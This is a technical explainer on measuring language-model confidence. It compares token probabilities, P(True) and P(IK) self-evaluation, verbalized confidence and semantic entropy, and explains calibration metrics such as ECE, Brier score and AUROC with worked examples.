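# Verbalized confidence versus token probabilities as language-model uncertainty signals

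## Background: what a model's confidence is and how it is scored

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. A user can compute it from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, have the model judge the answer true or false, or ask it to write a probability next to the answer, such as "80%". These methods can give different numbers for the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that came to different conclusions about which method works best.

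People need a model's confidence to decide whether to use an answer, check it or do without it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a clinic that passes a case to a doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. A software agent can also use confidence to choose between acting, asking the user and stopping. Developers rarely publish how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the release documents of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no such figure in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 was an exception.

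### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" and, to keep things small, a vocabulary of four tokens. The network first gives each token a score called a logit, which can be any real number. Here the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

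$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a token's probability, the logprob. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and lower probabilities have negative logprobs. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, has a model sort news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion playing in a symphony orchestra, the token "Art" had a logprob of −0.028, or 97.2%, and "Sports" had −4.28, or 1.4%. Logprobs are convenient because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logprob is the sum of their logprobs.

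Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The program divides every logit by a number $T$ before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at $T = 0.5$ and to 0.95 at $T = 0.1$. At $T = 10$ it drops to 0.27, close to the 0.25 it would have if all four tokens were equally likely. The tokens' ranking by probability is the same at every temperature.

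### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a network on billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. At each position in the text, the training procedure penalises the model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose "all" follows a certain context 44% of the time in the training text. If a model gives "all" probability $q$, this penalty for separating "all" from everything else averages at least $-0.44 \log q - 0.56 \log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.44$. Pretraining therefore pushes token probabilities towards how often people write each token in a given context, so a common error can be a very likely continuation.

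A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The penalty is the same as before, but it is computed only on the response.

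The next stage is preference fine-tuning, in which people or another model compare two candidate responses to each prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version. Training favors whichever response the judges preferred. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the rejected response admits to not knowing what malaria is. In another, the chosen response wrongly claims that all bottled processed foods in the United States count as smoothies. This objective does not tie a token's probability to a frequency in any text. Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. If the reward depends only on correctness, a lucky guess receives the same reward as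 an answer the model could have justified.

### One question, several confidences

The example below uses the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", from the prompts in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the model answers "George Washington", with probability 0.90 on "George" and, after that, 0.99 on "Washington". Token confidence is any score computed from these values. The plainest is the probability of the whole sequence,

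$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $n$ its number of tokens. Here it comes to $0.90 \times 0.99 = 0.891$. Long answers multiply more factors and so get smaller products, which is why researchers often take the $n$-th root. That gives $\sqrt{0.891} \approx 0.944$. So "token confidence" is already a small family of scores, and two members of it differ by five points on a two-token answer.

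To measure P(True), the user sends the model a second prompt that repeats the question, presents "George Washington" as a proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option (A).

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimated probability that it would answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on the network to predict this from the question alone, without a proposed answer. P(IK) should be near 1 for a question about the first president and much lower for one about the first mayor of a small town.

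Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks for a probability along with the answer, as in "George Washington, 95%". A phrase such as "almost certain" also counts. The model generates "95%" as tokens, like any other text, and may have put a probability of only 0.4 on writing "95" and 0.3 on writing "99", so a second run at the same temperature may well give 99%. The verbalized confidence in the first run is still 95%, because it depends on what the text means and not on how likely the model was to write it.

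Another signal, sampling frequency, requires only asking the same question repeatedly. If nineteen of twenty answers are Washington, the sampling frequency of that answer is 0.95.

P(True) combines features of verbalized confidence and token confidence. The model judges whether an answer is true, as in verbalized confidence, but the score is a token probability, as in token confidence. P(True) uses the probability of the token "True" rather than the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. For example, "It was George Washington" is a less likely string than "George Washington", so it has a lower sequence probability, but the model should be about as likely to judge either one "True".

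### Calibration and discrimination

Scoring any of these signals requires a confidence $c_i$ and a label $y_i$ for each answer, where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Answers to multiple-choice tests, short factual questions and math problems are easy to label. For an open-ended essay, it is often unclear what "correct" means, and the metrics below can't be used until that is defined.

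A signal is calibrated if confidence agrees with accuracy. Among all answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ should be correct:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

If a model is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes a language model's calibration in predicting the next token, which pretraining works on directly, from its calibration in answering questions, which is what a user cares about.

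Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the distance from this ideal. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Binning methods vary between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues used 10 with equal numbers of predictions, and *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports results with both kinds as a check. The choice can change ECE a good deal. Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9, three of them correct, and five with confidence 0.6, all correct. If the two groups are in separate bins, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are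 0.3 and 0.4, and ECE is 0.35. If they share one wide bin, the overconfidence and underconfidence mostly cancel, and ECE falls to 0.05.

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever scale it uses. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence, $c^+$, than a randomly chosen wrong one, $c^-$, with ties counting one half:

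$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The Brier score responds to both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

### Why a low ECE can be worthless

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table scores three ways of attaching confidence to those ten answers.

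| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (three correct), 0.6 for five (three correct) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the six correct, 0.6 for the four wrong | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 |

In the top row, accuracy is 0.6 in both groups. Confidence is therefore 0.3 too high in the group at 0.9 and matches accuracy in the group at 0.6. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. For the Brier score, the answers at 0.9 contribute $3 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 0.81 = 1.65$ and those at 0.6 contribute $3 \times 0.16 + 2 \times 0.36 = 1.2$, so the mean over ten answers is $2.85/10 = 0.285$. AUROC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in six pairs, the lower in six, and the same in twelve.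 Ties count as half, so AUROC is $(6 + 6)/24 = 0.5$.

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 makes ECE perfect and improves the Brier score, but confidence then no longer distinguishes doubtful answers from the rest. A user who wanted to send the doubtful answers to a human reviewer would have to send all ten or none. In the bottom row, a threshold anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 would separate every error from the correct answers, yet that row has the worst ECE of the three.

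Recent papers warn about constant confidence scores. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts its average accuracy on a dataset for every example, and therefore reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports the same three metrics for confidence from logits, stated numbers and phrases, and repeated sampling.

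The Brier score is harder to game because it includes both a calibration part and a part that depends on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. When every answer in a group has the same confidence, the calibration part is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, and the other part is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) within the groups. The scores in the table split into 0.045 + 0.24, 0 + 0.24 and 0.15 + 0. Brier scores from different tests are still hard to compare. If a model is right 90% of the time on a test, a constant confidence of 0.9 scores 0.09, which is better than any score in the table, even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar problem at low accuracy on programming problems, where small models failed so consistently that a low Brier score was almost trivial to get.

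### Rescaling a score

If a signal ranks answers well but its numbers are off, a correction learned from labelled examples can repair it. Temperature scaling is the simplest. It uses the same division by $T$ as sampling does, but here one fits $T$ to data instead of setting it by taste:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The fitting procedure runs the model on labelled examples outside its training data and picks the $T$ that gives the correct labels the highest total log-probability. A $T$ above 1 lowers overconfident probabilities. Scaling never changes the top choice, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. If the labelled set is small, the model may make no errors on it, and the best-fitting $T$ is then zero, which pushes every confidence to 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$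 at 1 or above as one safeguard. They also show that log-probabilities can replace logits, so the method needs only the probabilities of all the options from the model.

For a single confidence $c$, with "correct" and "wrong" as the two options, the formula becomes

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 2$, temperature scaling moves 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.6 to about 0.55. Applied to the top row of the table, this cuts ECE from 0.15 to 0.10. AUROC remains 0.5 because the order of the answers has not changed. Temperature scaling also can't fix some errors that could be corrected without reordering the answers. In the bottom row, the wrong answers have a confidence of 0.6 and should be near 0, but no temperature can move a confidence across 0.5. Isotonic regression can, because it fits any rising step function from confidence to observed accuracy.

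*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that verbalized confidence in four models had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27, which isotonic regression reduced to between 0.005 and 0.032. The AUROC of the same stated confidences was only 0.53 to 0.60. Rescaling that keeps the answers in order cannot raise the AUROC, so the weak ranking comes from the stated confidences themselves.

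## Confidence read from the probabilities of the answer's tokens

Several methods turn the probabilities of an answer's tokens into one number. For example, an answer might have three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 | 0.684 |
| Geometric mean (length-normalized) | cube root of 0.684 | 0.881 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.95) / 3 | 0.883 |
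| First-token probability | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The answer's three tokens have log probabilities of −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051. Their sum is −0.380, so the probability of the whole answer is $e^{-0.380} = 0.684$. Their mean is −0.127, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities is $e^{-0.127} = 0.881$. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean. Perplexity is 1.135 here, and a higher value means lower confidence.

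If every token has probability 0.95, the product is 0.60 for a ten-token answer and 0.36 for a twenty-token answer. The geometric mean, which normalizes for length, is 0.95 for both. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, noted that length normalization had worked in practice but had little theory behind it. It amounts to assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is roughly true for some tasks and false for others. It can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a twenty-token sentence names a city with probability 0.3 and each of the other nineteen tokens has probability 0.99, the product is 0.25 but the geometric mean is 0.93.

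The first-token probability requires only one number from the model, and it works when the first token determines the answer. But "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" both start with "John", so a probability of 0.95 on that token doesn't indicate which of the two the model will name. If the response opens with "The second president was", the first-token probability measures only how likely the model was to start with "The".

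Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems if the model answers with a letter. The user reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the answer position. If these are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, dividing each by their total of 0.95 gives a distribution over the options, with 0.63 on A.

### The probability of a wording

The product of the answer's token probabilities is the probability that the model would write exactly that string if it sampled at a temperature of 1. A user wants the probability that the claim is true, which can be very different.

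Suppose a model asked to name the first US president answers "Washington" 50% of the time, "George Washington" 35% of the time, and the name of another president otherwise. The most likely string has a probability of 0.5, but the model names the right person 85% of the time. (These probabilities include the token that ends the response. Without it, the probability of "Washington" would also cover every longer answer that begins with that word.) Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings still doesn't give the probability that the answer is right, since a model that has learned a common misconception may put a total of 0.95 on the different wordings of a false answer.

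In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described how different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability, which can change which answer ranks first. If a correct answer has two wordings at 0.3 each and a wrong answer has one at 0.4, the wrong answer ranks first. To correct for this, they reweighted each option by how likely its string already is in that type of task.

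*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing wordings cannot change the model's choice if all the strings outside the listed options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. The paper also reports that moving more probability onto the listed options did not reliably make models more accurate. Even when competing wordings cannot change the choice, the winning string's probability still understates how often the model would give that answer.

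### Lettered options in base models

Kadavath and colleagues avoided competing wordings by listing the answer options in the prompt and reading only the probabilities of the option letters. They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of tests by many contributors, and from four other sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

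In this format the largest models were well calibrated, even on a set of questions chosen to attract false answers. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. A model was not noticeably better calibrated on the BIG Bench tasks where it scored higher, so calibration did not simply follow from accuracy.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help. "None of the above" requires a model to judge whether each of the other options is correct on its own, whereas ordinary options only have to be compared with each other. A probability of 0.8 on an option's letter may therefore mean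 only that the other options look worse.

These are results from 2022 on base models, and the same team found much poorer calibration after RLHF.

### Adding up the wordings

Open questions come without letters, so the wordings have to be grouped afterwards. If $c$ is a set of strings with the same meaning, its probability is the sum over those strings:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

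Nobody can list every way to write "George Washington", but sampling can estimate the probability of that answer without such a list or any token probabilities. Each sampled answer has meaning $c$ with probability $p(c \mid x)$, whatever its wording. As the number of samples grows, the fraction of answers that mean George Washington approaches 0.85.

The difficult step is deciding which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They grouped two answers together if each followed from the other, given the question. To check this, they labelled 300 answers by hand. The model's classifications matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage.

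They then computed the entropy of the distribution over groups, which they called semantic entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is zero if every answer has the same meaning and grows as the probability spreads over different meanings. In one published example, a model gives three answers when asked for the capital of France, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Ordinary entropy is 0.94 regardless of what the answers mean. Semantic entropy is also 0.94 if the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", but it drops to 0.33 if they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", because the first two mean the same thing.

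With ten samples per question from a 30-billion-parameter base model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. The number of distinct meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained 1.89 meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, most of which used chat models. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True). They also introduced a discrete version that uses only the share of samples in each group. It performed about as well without needing logprobs, so they could apply it to GPT-4, whose logprobs were not available at the time.

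Semantic entropy detects errors that change from one sample to the next. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on another. If it answered G12D every time, semantic entropy would be zero, so the method would miss the error. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not help with errors a model learned consistently from its training data. The method can also fail when it groups answers by meaning. In one example, a model was asked when a broadcaster's digital service launched and answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The classifier split these into two meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

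*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) lists several later methods that try to reduce the computation semantic entropy needs or make it more precise. Semantic entropy probes estimate it from a network's internal state in a single run instead of five to ten. Kernel language entropy and a nearest-neighbour method called SNNE replace all-or-nothing grouping with degrees of similarity, which should help with cases like the launch date.

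*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) uses the plain product for one answer, without extra samples. Entropy is the uncertainty measure that follows from scoring a prediction by its log-probability. Scoring it instead as a hit or a miss on the likeliest string $y^*$ gives $1 - p(y^* \mid x)$. Aichberger and colleagues approximate $y^*$ by taking the likeliest token at each step, and argue against dividing by length. In their experiments, this score matched or beat the sampling methods across models and tasks. They point out that the semantic entropy papers left it out of their comparisons. The string-level entropy in Farquhar and colleagues' study was length-normalized, so its 0.691 does not show how the plain product would have done.

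This result is about ranking, so it is compatible with the paraphrase problem. If alternative wordings take a similar share of the probability on most questions, the product can still rank the doubtful answers last. But in the Washington example the product would be 0.5, which is a poor estimate of how often the model names Washington.

### The error in a handful of samples

A frequency from $m$ samples has a standard error of

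$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

where $p$ is the true probability of the answer. At $p = 0.7$ with ten samples, this is about 0.14. The estimate can take only eleven values, and a true 0.7 comes out as 0.6 or 0.8 more often than as 0.7. Fifty samples reduce the error to about 0.06.

Sampling estimates are also biased upward, because most users choose the most common answer and measure its share in the same samples. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, one of them usually leads by luck in ten samples, and the leader's share averages 0.62. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this a winner's curse in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They instead choose the answer from one batch of samples and measure its share in a second batch, which brings the average in this example back to 0.5. They prove that the second-batch share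 has a lower calibration error on questions where the top answers are close, and that the two methods nearly agree on easy questions. A large gap between the two shares therefore indicates a hard question. Experiments with five commercial models fit these predictions.

Entropy is biased in the other direction because small samples often miss rare meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that the usual discrete version is too low and proposes a correction. In its tests, an estimate of how many meanings the model could produce, including those missing from the sample, detected wrong answers better than many methods that are more complex. *SENECA* (2026) offers another correction for small samples and notes that methods of this kind typically sample only about ten answers.

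### When base models are calibrated over meanings

Kuhn and colleagues measured only how well semantic entropy ranks answers. They considered calibration impractical to test because that would require the total probability of every way to state an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated that total by sampling. For each question they drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct.

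More than 650 experiments tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered in a word or a full sentence were nearly always well calibrated. Size made little difference, and even models under a billion parameters were well calibrated. In the 2022 tests that used lettered multiple-choice questions, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated.

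Pretraining only rewards predicting the next token, so it is not obvious why it would produce this. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by considering a miscalibrated model. Suppose that on questions where 70% of the model's answers share one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of that answer slightly less likely would then lower the training loss. They prove that once no adjustment of this kind helps, the model is calibrated. They assume that pretraining finds all such easy improvements, and give partial arguments for this.

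Whether the improvement is easy depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on. To do that, it must predict before writing anything how often it will end up answering "Paris". This is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation.

The theory therefore predicts worse calibration when a model reasons before it answers. In the math experiments, base models were calibrated when they answered at once and underconfident when they first wrote out their reasoning. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. To test the explanation directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for base models of five sizes to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's own final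 answers. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. The theory makes no such prediction for models after preference fine-tuning, many of which were overconfident.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning has a different effect on the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Let $r$ be the reasoning a model writes before its answer $a$. The probability that it ends up with $a$ is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

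$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The token probabilities of the final answer give only $p(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question $x$ and the particular reasoning $r$ that precedes it. Suppose a model reaches 12 in 60% of its attempts at a problem and 15 in the other 40%. After a line such as "so the total is 15", the model will write "15" as its answer with a probability near 1. Token confidence is then about 0.99 for either answer, while sampling frequency gives 0.6 and 0.4.

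Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU. They asked each question twice, once for a letter alone and once for reasoning followed by a letter. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models, and raised it more when the answer was wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o, because reasoning also made GPT-4o more accurate. To hold accuracy constant, they then looked only at questions where a model chose the same letter both times, and ECE rose for all seven models.

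Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Cost of Reasoning*, using models that take images as well as text. They masked every mention of the final answer in reasoning a model had already written, then recomputed the probability of the same answer. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if a score ranks answers perfectly by correctness and 0 if it ranks them at random. On 3,900 questions about images, sequence probability scored 0.498 when the model answered directly and 0.141 after reasoning. Masking the answer raised the score to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Most of the drop on these questions therefore came from the answer's presence in the reasoning.

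Reasoning was less harmful to agreement among ten samples. On a set of visual math problems, it lowered the ratio for sequence probability from 0.432 to 0.219 but raised the ratio for agreement from 0.345 to 0.684. But reasoning lowered the ratio for agreement from 0.525 to 0.264 when the task was to name a pet's breed, where it also made the model slightly less accurate.

### Using the tokens of the reasoning as well

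If the answer's tokens carry little information after reasoning, the reasoning tokens may carry more. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, using five open models on three sets of math word problems. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports the same comparison and main finding.

Four of their scores need only the original response. Each is the arithmetic or geometric mean of the token probabilities, taken over either the whole response or the final answer. Two more scores, P(True) and Monte Carlo dropout, need extra runs. Monte Carlo dropout reruns the network on the same response several times with random parts switched off, and measures how much the predictions for the answer's tokens vary. The table gives the ECE of each score for Llama 3.1 8B.

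| | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 82.7% | 35.0% |
| Whole response, arithmetic mean | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.457 |
| Whole response, geometric mean | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.320 |
| Answer only, arithmetic mean | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Answer only, geometric mean | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.615 |
| P(True) | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.333 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.149 | 0.095 | 0.152 |

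The ECE of the answer-only scores is close to the model's error rate (0.176, 0.173 and 0.650 on the three sets), as it would be if confidence were near 1 on every answer. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a model trained to reason, ECE and error rate match to three decimal places on all three sets.

The arithmetic mean of token probabilities had a lower ECE when taken over the whole response than over the answer alone, in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of token probabilities through Llama's GSM8K responses. The averages for right and wrong responses started out similar, then gradually diverged as small differences added up over many tokens.

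However, some of the low ECE on the easier sets is probably luck. On GSM8K, the mean confidence must lie within 0.053 of the 82.4% accuracy. On GSMHard, an ECE of 0.457 implies a mean confidence of about 0.81 if the model was overconfident throughout. So the average token probability seems to have stayed near 0.8 while accuracy fell by more than half. Token probability is a fair estimate of accuracy only where accuracy is also near 0.8.

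Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, from 0.028 to 0.188. It needs about five extra runs, and Ma and colleagues tuned its dropout rate separately for each model and dataset but did not tune the other scores this way. They also found that adding P(True)'s true-or-false question to the end of the original response, instead of sending everything again in a new prompt, gave similar calibration and cut the tokens to process by 88%.

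Labelled examples can correct even the answer-only scores. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of the answer-only arithmetic mean on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and 50 examples were often enough for a large improvement. But when nearly all confidence scores are close to 1, the regression mostly replaces them with the average accuracy on the labelled examples, so the correction depends on how difficult those examples are. For Llama, a correction fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189.

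## Confidence from self-evaluation: P(True) and P(IK)

The token probabilities of an answer show how likely the model was to write it. Kadavath and colleagues tested two scores meant to show whether the answer is right. P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct, and P(IK) is its estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it knows the answer.

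### Showing the answer back to the model

P(True) takes two calls to the model:

1. The model answers the question, sampling at a temperature of 1.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a "Proposed Answer", offers the options (A) True and (B) False, and ends with "The proposed answer is:".

The score is the probability of option (A) as the continuation.

Kadavath and colleagues first tried this format on human-written answers. For each BIG Bench question, they had their base models separately judge the correct option and one random wrong option. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The same models had handled "none of the above" badly, so the true-or-false wording seems to have helped.

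Judging a model's own samples was harder. The tasks were TriviaQA, arithmetic, the math word problems of GSM8K, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage) and HumanEval (writing short Python functions). Without examples from the task, the largest model's scores separated right answers from wrong ones but were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. In arithmetic, almost every sample scored above 0.5, whether right or wrong. This is the paper's "zero-shot" condition, although the prompt contained six general examples written by hand.

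With twenty examples from the task, P(True) became well calibrated. AUROC improved much less, which suggests that the examples mostly taught the model how often such answers are right, and taught it less about which ones are right. The examples must be labeled, so twenty-shot P(True) needs much the same data as rescaling a score afterwards.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge samples from models of every size. Larger models were better judges, and samples from smaller models were easier for every model to judge. One likely reason is that a model samples a wrong answer only if it gave that answer a fair amount of probability. A large model may give a small model's mistake much less probability than it gave its own mistakes, which makes the small model's mistake easier to reject. The prompt also doesn't indicate whether the model judging a sample wrote it.

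P(True) was still useful for filtering. Answers that scored above 0.5 were far more accurate than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

### Adding five samples to the prompt

A variant of P(True) shows the model several of its own answers before it judges one. In the published example, the question is who the third US president was, and the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The model then judges whether James Monroe is correct. The list gives the model alternatives to compare and some information about how often it samples each answer, since Jefferson appears twice.

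The extra samples improved scores significantly on all the short-answer tasks. Combined with twenty examples, they gave the lowest Brier score on every task. They helped less on HumanEval and GSM8K, where answers are long. Kadavath and colleagues also found that larger models often write several different correct programs for one problem, so seeing five different programs is weak evidence about whether any of them works.

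### A normalized score for chat models

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, brought the method to recent open chat models. After the model answers, a follow-up message asks "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." The score is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

where both probabilities are for the first token of the reply. If "Yes" has probability 0.3 and "No" has 0.1, with the rest on other openings, the score is 0.75. The software retrieves the twenty likeliest tokens and counts a word missing from that list as 0. The check costs one generated token, plus the processing of the prompt.

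The original P(True) uses only the probability of the option label, although Xie and colleagues describe it as using the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Their own score is therefore similar to P(True). The main differences are that it divides the label's probability by the two options' total and needs no examples.

Four of the study's seven tasks have fixed labels, and for these the confidence is the normalized probability of the label. The other three, GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, use self-evaluation. The table shows results for GSM8K and for TriviaQA without supporting documents.

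| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | GSM8K accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.2% | 0.829 | 0.255 | 92.5% | 0.773 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.0% | 0.859 | 0.181 | 96.4% | 0.787 | 0.026 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.4% | 0.775 | 0.411 | 86.1% | 0.686 | 0.121 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.0% | 0.814 | 0.231 | 92.9% | 0.801 | 0.045 |
| GLM-4 9B | 60.5% | 0.748 | 0.315 | 65.4% | 0.734 | 0.137 |

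The scores rank answers fairly well for a method that uses no examples, but they are poorly calibrated on TriviaQA. Their ECE is lower on GSM8K mostly because accuracy is high there. Qwen3 4B has an ECE of 0.069 on GSM8K, and it would have an ECE of 0.075 if its confidence were 1 on every answer.

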